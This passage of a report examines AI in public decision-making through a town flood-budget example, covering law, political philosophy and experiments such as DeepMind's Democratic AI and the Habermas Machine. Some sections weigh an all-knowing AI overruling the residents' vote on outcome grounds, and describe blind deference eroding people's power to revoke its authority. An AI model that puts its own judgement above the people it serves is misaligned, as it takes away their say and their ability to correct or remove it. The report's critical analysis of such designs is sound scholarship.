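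Averages can also hide who gets help. Suppose half of the 2,000 people are used to official paperwork and 18% of them appeal, while only 2% of the other half do. The overall rate is still 10%, but 144 of the corrections go to the first half and 16 to the second. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour, so appeals tend to reduce the errors that harm confident people and leave other errors uncorrected.

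A high success rate on appeal doesn't show how often the agency makes mistakes. If 2,000 of its 40,000 decisions were wrong, its error rate would be 5%, but no one could work that out from the 200 appeals alone. An audit of 400 randomly chosen decisions would find about 20 errors, from which the agency could estimate the rate. A court or auditor could then order it to recheck every decision made by the same method, which could correct all 2,000 errors.

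Individual appeals work even less well for the flood budget, because there is only one decision. Under the original figures, drains lead by 160. A harbour resident who proves that the wall is worth 12 to them instead of 10 adds only 2 to the wall's total, so 81 residents would have to win such appeals to change the choice. An effective appeal has to challenge something that affects everyone's figures, such as the probability of a surge or the weights, and it has to come before building starts. If the town wrongly builds the wall, it loses only £16,000 overall compared with drains, but the valley loses £128,000. The council can compensate the valley afterwards or require a waiting period before work starts, and the waiting period is much cheaper.

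### What the forum may see

Checking a resident's figures may mean learning a lot about the resident. For example, a household might value the wall at 40 because someone there depends on a dialysis machine. An auditor would have to learn about the illness to check that number. If the council publishes the record so that anyone can check it, the neighbours will learn about the illness too, and removing the name won't help much on a street with ten houses.

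Computer scientists have a way to measure this conflict, known as differential privacy. The council adds random noise to a figure before publishing it, so that the published figure hardly depends on any one person. A number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise. Suppose the town caps every report at 20 and publishes only the drains' lead of 160. Under the standard method, the probability that the noise makes the wall appear to be ahead is

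$$\frac{1}{2}e^{-160\varepsilon/20}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the published figure names the wrong winner about 0.02% of the time, but one person's presence can make some published results up to 2.7 times as likely. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that factor falls to about 1.1, which is strong protection, but the figure names the wrong winner 22% of the time. Noise most obscures close decisions, which most need public scrutiny.

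The town could instead let a few auditors see everything under a duty of secrecy and publish only their conclusions. That protects the household with the dialysis machine, but residents then have to trust the auditors, who also need someone to answer to. People may also answer less frankly if they know that officials will read their interviews.

Permission to use personal data for one purpose doesn't cover all others. The actor Anila Bisha lent her face and voice to Diella when it was an assistant on Albania's online portal. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she sued, arguing that her contract did not allow the government to turn the assistant into a minister. The government called the lawsuit unfounded. A town that interviewed residents about flooding would face the same objection if it later used the interviews to build digital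 twins for housing decisions.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can't always avoid this rule by having a person sign off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

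In 2025 the same court ruled that a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. A language model's explanation, however fluent, would not meet this standard if it differed from the real procedure.

The EU's AI Act also requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. These duties have not yet taken effect, although the Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products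 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

These rules cover the report's cases unevenly. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes reclaiming public benefits, which was Robodebt's purpose. But the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so an averaging formula like Robodebt's would probably fall outside it, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply. Neither law fits a flood budget well, because the decision is about a whole town rather than an identified person, and choosing between a wall and drains is not clearly among the Act's listed uses. Even where the logging duty applies, organisations that use a high-risk system may have to keep its logs for only six months, while the town's sea wall would stand for eighty years.

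## Whether the AI has a right to decide

Suppose the town's system had complete information, including exactly what every resident wants and the fact that a storm surge is coming this winter. The wall's total would be 4,320, against 2,480 for drains. But only the 200 harbour residents gain more from the wall, so drains would win a vote by 800 to 200. If the system orders the wall, the town as a whole will be £184,000 better off than with drains. Does that gain give the system the right to order it?

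Philosophers disagree about such cases even when the ruler is human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can judge democracy by its outcomes or by qualities of the method itself, such as its fairness when people disagree. In instrumental theories, legitimacy depends only on outcomes, while procedural theories also require a decision-maker to get and use its power in the right way.

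### The case from good results

*Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson 2019) defends the instrumental view, that a society should have whichever political system would produce the best consequences, judged by impartial moral standards. A poor system can therefore be the right one if every available alternative would be worse. People who accept this view can still support democracy in most modern countries, because it usually works best there.

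Rulers learn what people want from votes, and voters can remove bad rulers through elections. A system that knew everyone's preferences wouldn't need votes to learn them, but the town might still need a way to remove it, since it could still serve its developer. Arneson's test therefore applies to the whole arrangement over time, including who controls the software. If the system also acted impartially and nobody could corrupt it, it would be allowed to build the wall under his view.

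In Arneson's main example, five strangers stuck high on a mountain have to rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers and two are novices. The novices want an equal say because the choice of route affects all five equally. The mountaineers refuse and, being stronger, force the novices to follow. Arneson sides with the mountaineers. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if their involvement makes it worse and imposes serious, avoidable harm on other people. He says this would hold even if a mistake meant only broken bones or an extra night in the cold, and even if the descent lasted a lifetime.

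The climbers all want to get down safely, so the experts only need to know how. But the harbour and hill residents want different things, and knowing about tides doesn't settle whose loss matters more. An instrumentalist could reply that moral questions also have better and worse answers, and that a good enough system might produce the better ones, but the residents would then need some way to recognise that it had.

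### The case from equal standing

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about justice and tend to confuse their own interests with everyone's. He thinks a society can show its members that it treats them as equals only by giving each an equal say. Marmor reaches a similar conclusion from fairness in *Authority Equality and Democracy*. He considers fairness part of what makes an authority legitimate, and thinks that in politics it requires an equal distribution of power.

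The system counts each pound of benefit equally, but it gives no weight to whether the residents think that is the right way to decide. Many of them might prefer the rule that gives everyone's utilities the same range, under which drains would still win. Knowing everyone's preferences and all the facts doesn't show which rule is right. The political philosopher Valentini argues that justice itself requires democracy where reasonable people disagree deeply about justice, but that where their disagreement is thin, we have reason to value democracy at most as a means to other ends. She thinks deep disagreement is pervasive in real politics.

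Arneson replies that an equal vote doesn't guarantee equal standing. He imagines a mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland where a stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics, even though every Catholic can vote. A powerful leader who made everyone else treat one another as equals might do more for equal standing. Christiano can accept part of this, because he holds that a majority loses its authority when it denies people basic rights. The flood vote is a harder case for Arneson, since the 800 residents who prefer drains aren't trying to subordinate anyone.

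According to Arneson, the philosopher Niko Kolodny bases democracy on the value of relating to one another as social equals. On Kolodny's account, people need equal influence over political decisions, but that influence could be zero for everybody, for example if a random process that nobody controlled made the decisions. Unlike a human leader, an AI outside anyone's control might meet this requirement, because no resident would rank above another. In practice, somebody trains the system, updates it and can switch it off, and that person would have far more influence than a resident with one vote.

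Philip Pettit's theory of freedom is less favourable to such a system. Pettit thinks people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. In an example Arneson discusses, a troll under a bridge could stop people crossing but is certain never to do so. Pettit's theory implies that the troll still dominates them. Arneson answers that such harmless domination is much less bad than actual bullying, and worth accepting if it is the only way to prevent bullying. A perfectly benevolent flood system would resemble the troll, but anyone defending it with Arneson's answer would have to show that the town couldn't protect the harbour without giving the system such power.

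### Why knowing better is not enough

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), denies that expertise gives anyone the right to rule. The argument he opposes is that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and that some people know better than others which outcomes those are. On this argument, those people should be in charge because they are more likely to make good decisions. Estlund can grant that the experts are right and still deny that they should be in charge. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but still needs the patient's consent.

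A patient who refuses an operation mostly affects their own health, whereas the town has to make one decision for everyone. That decision will bind some people who reject it, even if it is made by majority vote. Estlund answers that rule by experts, unlike equal voting, requires ranking citizens by wisdom. Reasonable people can reject any such ranking, since the test behind it may contain a bias nobody has noticed.

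This answer is weaker against an AI, because an AI can have the final say without any citizen ranking above another. But residents could still suspect the company that trained the AI of hidden bias.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, adapts Estlund's argument to software. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow both participation and understanding, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both. This concern is separate from privacy, because every resident could agree to share their data and still be unable to follow what the system did with it.

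Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each new item to any shelf with space. Unrelated products sit side by side, and workers can find them only by following a route the software plots. Everybody knows the system is meant to save space and time, but no person could keep track of the barcodes and shelves.

Danaher thinks people need to know more than a system's purpose if it can coerce them. A taxpayer who is audited should be able to examine the factors behind the audit, without having to understand every line of code. He sees three obstacles to this. Companies and governments keep their programs secret, machine-learning systems often can't show why they produced a result, and new programs usually run on top of many older ones. Even if the programmers understood everything, the public would still be deferring to a small group of experts, which Estlund had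 already argued against.

The flood table would satisfy the demand for understanding, since anyone can check its nine figures and three totals. The demand for participation is harder to satisfy when a system already has all the information. Residents then have none to add, so a meeting with them could change the result only if they had the power to reject it.

Danaher doesn't recommend dismantling such systems. He thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and outcomes, and algorithms can improve both, for example by finding tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss or by avoiding some of the prejudices of officials. A town might reasonably accept some loss of understanding in return for much better flood protection. A council that uses software still owes duties to the public. If someone objects that opacity does damage only by letting officials escape such duties, and that software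 has none, the objection mainly shifts the duty to explain from the software to the council.

### Explaining power to the people under it

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions about power: what someone uses it for, how they exercise it, and whether they have the right to hold it. He calls the second question "legitimacy" and the third "authority", though he notes in *Lecture I* (2024) that most political philosophers use "legitimacy" for the third. For the all-knowing system, only the first question has a good answer. Lazar holds that the right to govern must come from the governed community, through democratic procedures. By this standard, the system may not order the wall unless the town has authorised it to make such decisions.

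The authorisation also has to be public. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. The stranger may be a constable, but you have no way to find out, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. The flood system has a similar problem, because a resident who hears it announce the wall can't tell whether it knows everything, as stipulated, or is merely confident.

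Lazar concludes that people who govern through software owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the individuals affected. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they are using their power properly. For that, the citizen needs the rules and evidence behind a decision, signs of whether a small change in the data would have reversed it, and a record of who authorised whom, all the way back to the public, but not an account of the model's internal mathematics. Albania's Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea in its ruling on Diella.

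Some people would rather have an accurate decision than one they can understand. Patients, for example, often prefer a drug that works to one whose action doctors can explain. Lazar answers that trials can test the drug, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. These conditions often don't hold in politics. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts another arrest, nobody will know what the defendant would have done if released. Likewise, once the town has spent its money on the wall, it can't observe how the winter would have gone with drains.

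Another objection is that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. Lazar replies that officials can still show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated similar cases alike, without describing their private thoughts. When a public explanation would help people cheat, he says, the decision can be explained to elected representatives in private.

He also thinks understanding matters even when nothing goes wrong. Someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and is always lucky is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices for reasons they understand. A town that always obeyed an infallible machine would be in the same position as the horoscope follower.

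Lazar leaves room for emergencies, in which a sufficiently valuable goal can justify power that lacks proper authority, but only if there is no less objectionable way to achieve something comparable. The flood system has a less objectionable way. It could tell everyone that a surge is coming, propose a deal based on that knowledge, and let the residents decide. With a surge certain, the wall gives each harbour resident £1,800 more than drains would. If each paid £880, they could compensate the valley and the hill in full for giving up drains, and all 1,000 residents could then vote for the wall without loss. The council could lend the money to any harbour residents who don't have £880.

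### What a vote shows that a prediction does not

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a supercomputer called Multivac interviews one voter and then decides who should run the United States. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) ask why we shouldn't replace elections with a reliable machine of this kind. They support using AI to help a public understand its own opinions, but they oppose letting AI make binding decisions.

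Their first argument is that voting makes people's equality visible. Voters decide for themselves how to express their preference, and everyone knows that each vote counts once and that everyone else knows it too. A system that infers preferences turns people's words and data into numbers by a process they can't inspect. In the town's original table, replacing drains with the wall changes the total by 8 for each harbour resident and by 1 for each hill resident. That difference reflects real stakes if the estimates are right, but a hill resident can't see whether the system has measured everyone's stakes in the same way, whereas anyone can watch a ballot count.

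On online consultation platforms such as Polis, participants vote on one another's statements. Nobody can read thousands of statements, so platforms increasingly use models to predict the missing votes. If 1,000 residents each voted on 50 of 500 statements, the model would supply 450,000 of the 500,000 votes. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) argue that checking how many individual predictions are correct isn't enough, so they also test whether the completed votes preserve the pattern of agreement, conflict and minority support. That can show whether the completed votes represent the group accurately, but each resident would still have 450 votes in their name that they never cast.

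Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge that equal votes have a weakness too, since equal participation doesn't guarantee equal consideration of everyone's interests. The vote for drains is perfectly transparent, but it leaves 200 people to face a surge without a wall.

Their second argument, on answerability, is that language models can produce a plausible justification for almost any choice and have no stable commitments that others could hold them to. An elected official may rationalise too, but is a moral agent who is liable for misusing a principle. Future models may become more consistent, which would weaken the claim about justifications and commitments but would not make the models liable.

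The third argument, which bears most directly on the all-knowing system, is that authority should be conditional, so that the people who granted it can take it back. But if everyone believes that a machine's judgement is better than any human's, nobody seems qualified to overrule it. Revel and Pénigaud call the result blind deference. If the town votes to authorise the system and keeps the right to cancel, that meets Lazar's main demand at the start. But after 20 years of good decisions, the residents may have no independent way to judge the next one, and their right to cancel will be much harder to use.

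They also reject the test case's assumption that the town, like each resident, has preferences that a system could discover. A resident's preferences may be such facts, but they argue that a collective will doesn't exist apart from some procedure for expressing it. Different fair procedures can give different results, as they do for the flood budget, and more data about individuals wouldn't show which result the town "really" wants.

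Developers face the same disagreement when they decide which values to give an AI. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three approaches: collecting moral judgements from large numbers of people, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written list of principles. They argue that none of these approaches gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept a controversial output, either as probably correct or as politically binding. Most of the people who rate a chatbot's answers may be mistaken, and the public did not elect them. If residents chose the flood system's rule by vote, those who lost would have a political reason to accept its decisions, even if they still thought the rule was wrong.

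### Whether people accept the decision

Surveys can measure whether people regard a decision-maker as legitimate, but not whether it has the right to decide. People may accept a ruler out of habit or because someone deceived them, and they may reject one they properly elected. Acceptance still matters in practice, since a council that can't get residents to comply won't govern for long.

In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an experiment with 572 participants about who should set the European Union's budget. It compared decisions by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, and by the two together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated politicians and AI together about as highly as politicians alone for the quality of the process and its results, but tended to see an AI deciding alone as illegitimate. The arrangements were hypothetical,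 and few people had used a capable chatbot at the time, so the answers are a poor guide to opinion today.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a decision to accept it as fair. They recruited 181 paid participants in the United States, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives. About half first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and their views on work. Later, all participants voted on three proposals: to raise the minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and to give strong priority to domestic applicants over foreign ones.

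About half of each group then saw an interactive display of other participants, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted, from their interviews, that they would support the proposal. Users had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear recordings of those people describing relevant experiences. On average they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes. The other half saw no display. At the end, every participant learned that the decision had gone against them.

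The table shows the display's effects on people who hadn't had the interview, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Sense that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Measured change in support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

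The effects on understanding and trust are large, while those on compliance and having a say are smaller and fall just short of statistical significance. Participants who saw the display also regarded others as more rational and worthy of respect, but weren't clearly more willing to talk with those people. They trusted the decision more without agreeing with it more, as losers' consent requires.

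The result was quite different for people who had given an interview. The researchers estimated each outcome $Y$ with the equation

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1 I+\beta_2 V+\beta_3 IV+\text{controls},$$

where $I$ is 1 for someone who had the interview and $V$ is 1 for someone who saw the display. For trust, $\beta_2$ was 0.71 and $\beta_3$ was −0.53. The display therefore raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. That is a guess, but it matters for the town, whose system would need to interview the residents before it could show them one another's experiences. The interview had a benefit of its own, because without the display it raised people's sense of being heard by 0.51.

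In follow-up conversations, one participant objected that majority support was no reason for a decision, because it didn't show whether the policy was good. Others wanted a chance to revise the proposals or vote again. Participants generally liked using AI to collect and summarise views but didn't want it to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high. The experiment didn't test that arrangement, because it presented each outcome as the result of a majority vote.

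The vote was also simulated. The researchers had arranged for everyone to lose and selected the profiles so that the average support displayed matched the announced result. Some participants who hadn't seen the display correctly suspected that someone had rigged the process. Those who saw it trusted the outcome more, although their outcome was just as artificial.

The experiment gave everyone the same experience, which was a reasonable way to study losing. But no participant's wages changed, and people may be less forgiving when a decision costs them £1,800 and floods their kitchen. The experiment also can't show which part of the display worked, whether the effect lasts, or how people would respond to a decision in their favour.

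A council considering such a display would need to know whether it helps residents judge decisions or simply makes them more trusting. It could test this by showing some volunteers a sound decision and others one that auditors had found badly wrong, each with the same kind of recordings. If trust rose equally for both, the council would have a reason not to use the display.

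## Designs that hand over less

The town could give an AI system part of the work and keep control of the final vote, the rules, or how developers build the system. The table compares six such designs with a central AI system that decides everything.

| Design | What the AI must observe | Who answers for the result | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central decision-maker | Everyone's utilities and the state of the world | Whoever the town named beforehand | An unnoticed error in either changes the decision |
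| AI proposes, people vote | How people vote on proposals | The voters, and whoever limits the proposals | It finds plans that a narrow majority likes at everyone else's expense |
| AI drafts common ground | Opinions in people's own words | The body that adopts the text | People agree on words that settle nothing |
| AI advises officials | The likely effects of each option | The official who signs | Officials sign without checking |
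| One AI representative per person | Each person's views | Each person for their own instructions, but nobody clearly for the total | Representatives share the same errors, and people stop paying attention |
| AI follows negotiated norms | Whether an option breaks a rule | Those who make and interpret the rules | The rules are unclear, or nobody can agree on them |
| The public controls development | People's views on data, goals and tests | The developer, against requirements the public set | Few people take part, and the developer keeps the real power |

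### Voting on what the AI proposes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, had an AI design a rule for sharing money and then let people vote on it. Participants played online in groups of four. In each round, players received coins and chose how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players. In the most unequal games, one player received ten coins a round and the other three received two each.

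Suppose the rich player pays in five coins and the others pay in all they have. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar rules divide it very differently.

| Rule for dividing the fund | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

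Equal sharing rewards people who pay in nothing, and contributions fell over time under that rule. The second rule preserves the initial inequality. The third gives the rich player back less than they paid in, so they have little reason to contribute.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played and voted, then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. The resulting rule resembled the third but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half their coins. Then 2,508 new participants played under the AI's rule and one of the others before voting. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the second rule and 54.5% against the third, although it did no better than the third in the most unequal games. It also won 63.3% of votes against human referees who had trained for about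 an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

Data about real people mattered. When the researchers trained a rule on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings, the rule neglected the rich player, who soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. Human voters preferred the original AI rule to this one by 57.2% to 42.8%.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a shared resource that runs out unless people give something back. Their AI was more generous when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to people who hadn't reciprocated. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, which worked about as well as the AI and was more popular. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026)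 extends the approach, in simulation, to networks of overlapping resources and also turns the AI's policy into readable rules. A council could inspect such a rule before adopting it, without having to trust the AI that found it.

Unlike the town's residents, the voters in the 2022 experiment had tried both rules before choosing, and they were playing for only a few pounds. An AI that seeks majority support may also win it at the minority's expense. If the town allowed unequal refunds, the AI could divide the £128,000 refund by giving 21 valley residents £510 each and every hill resident £244. All 501 of them would prefer this to drains, so the plan would win by two votes, although drains are worth almost twice as much to the town. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of majority tyranny and suggest protections for minorities. They also reject "AI government" and present their method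 as a way to design policies that elected people would decide whether to use.

### Drafting common ground

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the Habermas Machine, a system DeepMind researchers presented in 2024 that drafts statements people with different views might all accept. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the winners. Members vote on these, criticise the winning statement and receive revised versions.

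More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, as *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight. But the groups had at most five members, and agreeing on a statement didn't commit anyone to spending money.

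The system's makers suggest scaling it to 1,000 residents by forming 100 tables of ten, combining their statements in groups of ten, and then combining the ten results. This would produce 111 statements, and residents could check the one from their own table. In the flood case, randomly chosen tables would average two harbour residents each. If those two failed to get the wall into their table's statement, nobody at the next stage would read about it. A final statement that the town should "protect all residents at reasonable cost" might win everyone's approval without helping the council choose between the wall and drains.

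Some critics object to consensus as a goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, the scholar Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. A harbour resident who refuses to sign a bland compromise may be telling the council something it needs to know.

Local governments have begun to use related tools. In the London borough of Camden, a trial called Waves asked residents what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that more than 1,200 replied, and that 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, discussed the subject in three online sessions. The organisers then took the group's ideas back to other residents. According to Camden Council, the process ran from September 2025 to March 2026. mySociety's *Waves trialling a new AI powered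 digital deliberation process* says the technology was meant to help participants find areas of consensus and work through trade-offs.

Demos, a think tank that helped run the trial, reports very positive feedback, though several participants wanted to see one another during the audio-only discussions. We can't tell from the organisers' impressions how much the AI contributed. Choosing the 41 people at random also couldn't correct for the absence of those who never answered the first question.

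Most public uses of AI in consultation are more modest. A study by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, looked at 50 cases in 22 countries. *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), the foundation's press release as carried by Vietnam Investment Review, says governments mainly use AI to sort comments, answer questions and translate. In Cambridge in 2024, one such tool roughly halved the time it took to analyse a consultation.

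### Advising the people who decide

Ukraine's digital ministry is testing an AI that analyses government acts before officials approve them. For each act, it produces a table showing who would benefit, such as the state, a financial or industrial group, or a particular business, and rates the effects on citizens and businesses as positive, neutral or negative. The acting minister, Oleksandr Borniakov, described the project in an interview reported in 24tv.ua's *Майбутнє без помилок*. The ministry eventually wants the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to receive this analysis for every bill and cabinet decision. It also thinks AI could draft budgets to meet goals such as 2% growth with higher pay for soldiers and no cut in military spending.

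Officials make the final decision, and the ministry says they can't yet fully rely on the results. The notes could still help expose hidden interests, since an official who reads that an act benefits one company and then approves it will find it harder to claim ignorance. This only works if a court or parliament can also see the note.

Simple ratings also leave out how large each effect is. In the town, such a note would rate the wall as positive for the harbour and the valley and neutral for the hill, and drains as positive for all three. The ratings would be the same if a surge were certain, although the wall would then be by far the better choice. The council should therefore ask for the size of each effect and its margin of error.

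Officials may also come to approve whatever the AI recommends. To check for this, the council could have them write down a provisional decision before they read the note. If they always switched to the AI's choice, even when auditors later found it wrong, the named official would be formally responsible for decisions the AI was in effect making.

### One representative for each person

Shareholders rarely have time to study every company proposal, so Fulay and colleagues suggested in 2025 that each investor in a fund could have an AI representative. It would learn the investor's views, vote on proposals and explain its votes, and the investor could correct it. If $v_i$ is investor $i$'s share of the money in the fund and $\pi_i$ is the predicted probability that they would support a proposal, the fund estimates total support as

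$$\sum_i v_i\pi_i.$$

The fund could either add up the probabilities or round each one to a yes or no first. This choice can decide the vote. Suppose the town gave every resident a representative with one vote. If 600 residents each had a 55% chance of supporting a new pumping station and 400 had a 10% chance, rounding would give 600 votes in favour, but adding up the probabilities would give only 370, and the proposal would fail. The town would have to choose the method before seeing any predictions.

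This design helps with accountability because residents know their own opinions better than any auditor does, so each can check their own representative. But the 2% take-up of Vanguard's voting scheme suggests that few would bother. Fulay and colleagues warn that people may stop paying attention to decisions once an AI votes for them, though they also think explanations of surprising votes could get investors more involved. They note that the law on who is responsible for a misrepresented vote is unsettled. They haven't tested the proposal with a real fund.

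Digital twins make systematic errors, so a thousand representatives running on one language model would not vote independently. If the model underestimated how much poorer residents care about flooding, those residents' representatives would all make the same error when they voted.

Counting separate votes also leaves out discussion. An AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves residents' time, but a resident who skipped the discussion would have to accept changes in their representative's position even though their own view hadn't changed.

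### Agreeing on rules instead of adding up preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should meet standards that people negotiate separately for each kind of system, instead of maximising preferences. A self-driving car would follow traffic rules, for example, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. People could debate these standards without understanding how the system works, and the AI would have to follow a limited set of rules instead of estimating everyone's utilities.

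They also think their approach is politically more realistic than an impartial planner for all humanity, which they say no capable developer has an incentive to build. Even a company with a public-spirited mission has to raise money from investors and obey its home government. Norms require less generosity, since each party can accept limits on its own system in return for limits on others'.

Norms also have an incentive problem, because a developer far ahead of its competitors might gain little from a mutual agreement and refuse to sign. Negotiated norms are most likely to work while several parties can still harm one another or need one another's cooperation.

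A norm can greatly reduce what the town's AI has to know. Suppose residents agree that a flood scheme must benefit every district. The wall doesn't benefit the hill and the refund doesn't benefit the harbour, so only drains qualify. The AI doesn't need to know how large any benefit is or how likely a surge is. But the rule would require drains even if a surge were certain, and the town would then lose £184,000 compared with building the wall.

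Norms need interpretation too. If the wall kept the road to the hospital open, hill residents would benefit a little. Somebody would have to decide whether a benefit of £1 each was enough, and that decision could determine whether the wall was allowed. Unless the town gives this job to a court or the council, the AI or its supplier will end up doing it.

People may also fail to agree on a norm at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies:

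- An AI could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to.
- Where systems hardly affect outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own.
- Agreeing on a few rules should be easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's gains and losses.

The last reply is the strongest. Working out what people would agree to raises many of the same problems as predicting their preferences. The town also can't give each district its own flood budget if the money covers only one project. The authors accept that disagreement is more dangerous when AI systems seriously harm others, but they hope people would still negotiate minimum safety standards.

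### Controlling how the system is built

By the time residents can vote on an AI's proposal, the AI's developer has chosen the data, the goal and the tests. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the people affected should have a say at each of these stages, starting with whether to build the system. Most residents could not judge a model's architecture, but they might have views on how explainable the model should be, and organisations with technical expertise could represent them.

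The paper links each stage to a known kind of collective decision. People could elect the tests that a system must pass, much as voters elect a committee, and then set each pass mark at the median of everyone's proposals. Suppose five councillors propose 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% as the highest acceptable chance of choosing the wrong flood scheme. The pass mark would be 10%, and the councillor who proposed 50% couldn't raise it by proposing 90% instead.

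Bachmann and colleagues also treat the finished system as a voting rule. It takes a question $X$ and everyone's stated preferences $P_1,\dots,P_n$, and produces a result $Y$:

$$Y=f(X,P_1,\dots,P_n).$$

Auditors can then test it for properties that a good voting rule should have. One is that nobody should get a worse result by taking part. An auditor could run the system with and without each resident's input and count how often taking part makes that resident worse off. Equal treatment alone isn't enough, because a system that ignores everyone treats them all equally. So the auditor could also compare the system's answer with the one it gives when it ignores everyone. If everyone prefers the answer that ignores them, something has gone wrong.

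Auditors could also check whether the same people keep losing across many decisions. By one standard of proportional fairness, harbour residents, who make up a fifth of the town, should be able to influence at least a fifth of its decisions.

The framework doesn't include ready-made procedures, and the paper reports no trials with real residents. The paper leaves open how much weight each group should have at each stage, though it says people should settle that democratically too. Asking the public about every stage would take a lot of time, so the most active groups could easily dominate. A small town buying a finished product may have no influence over its training data, but it can still reject a system that fails its tests.

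### When the AI should hand a decision back

A town that lets an AI make some decisions needs a rule for which ones to return to people. A simple rule is that people decide whenever the margin between the best two options is smaller than the error in the estimates. Drains lead the wall by 160, but if the AI has interviewed 20 harbour residents, the sampling error is about 180, so the AI shouldn't choose.

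If $M$ is the margin and $s_1,s_2,\dots$ are the typical sizes of independent errors, the system hands the decision back when

$$M<k\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2+\cdots}.$$

The simple rule sets $k$ at 1. When the margin only just passes that test, the system has about a 16% chance of ranking the two options in the wrong order. With $k=2$, the chance falls to about 2%, but people have to make more of the decisions themselves.

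The oceanographer's estimate of the surge probability adds a second source of error to the sampling. If that estimate is typically off by 0.05, the wall's total will typically be off by 200, and the two errors combined come to about 270. Interviewing all 200 harbour residents would remove the sampling error, but the remaining error of 200 would still be larger than the margin. In other cases a few more questions may be enough to decide, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that a mediator could ask people for clarification when it is very unsure of their preferences.

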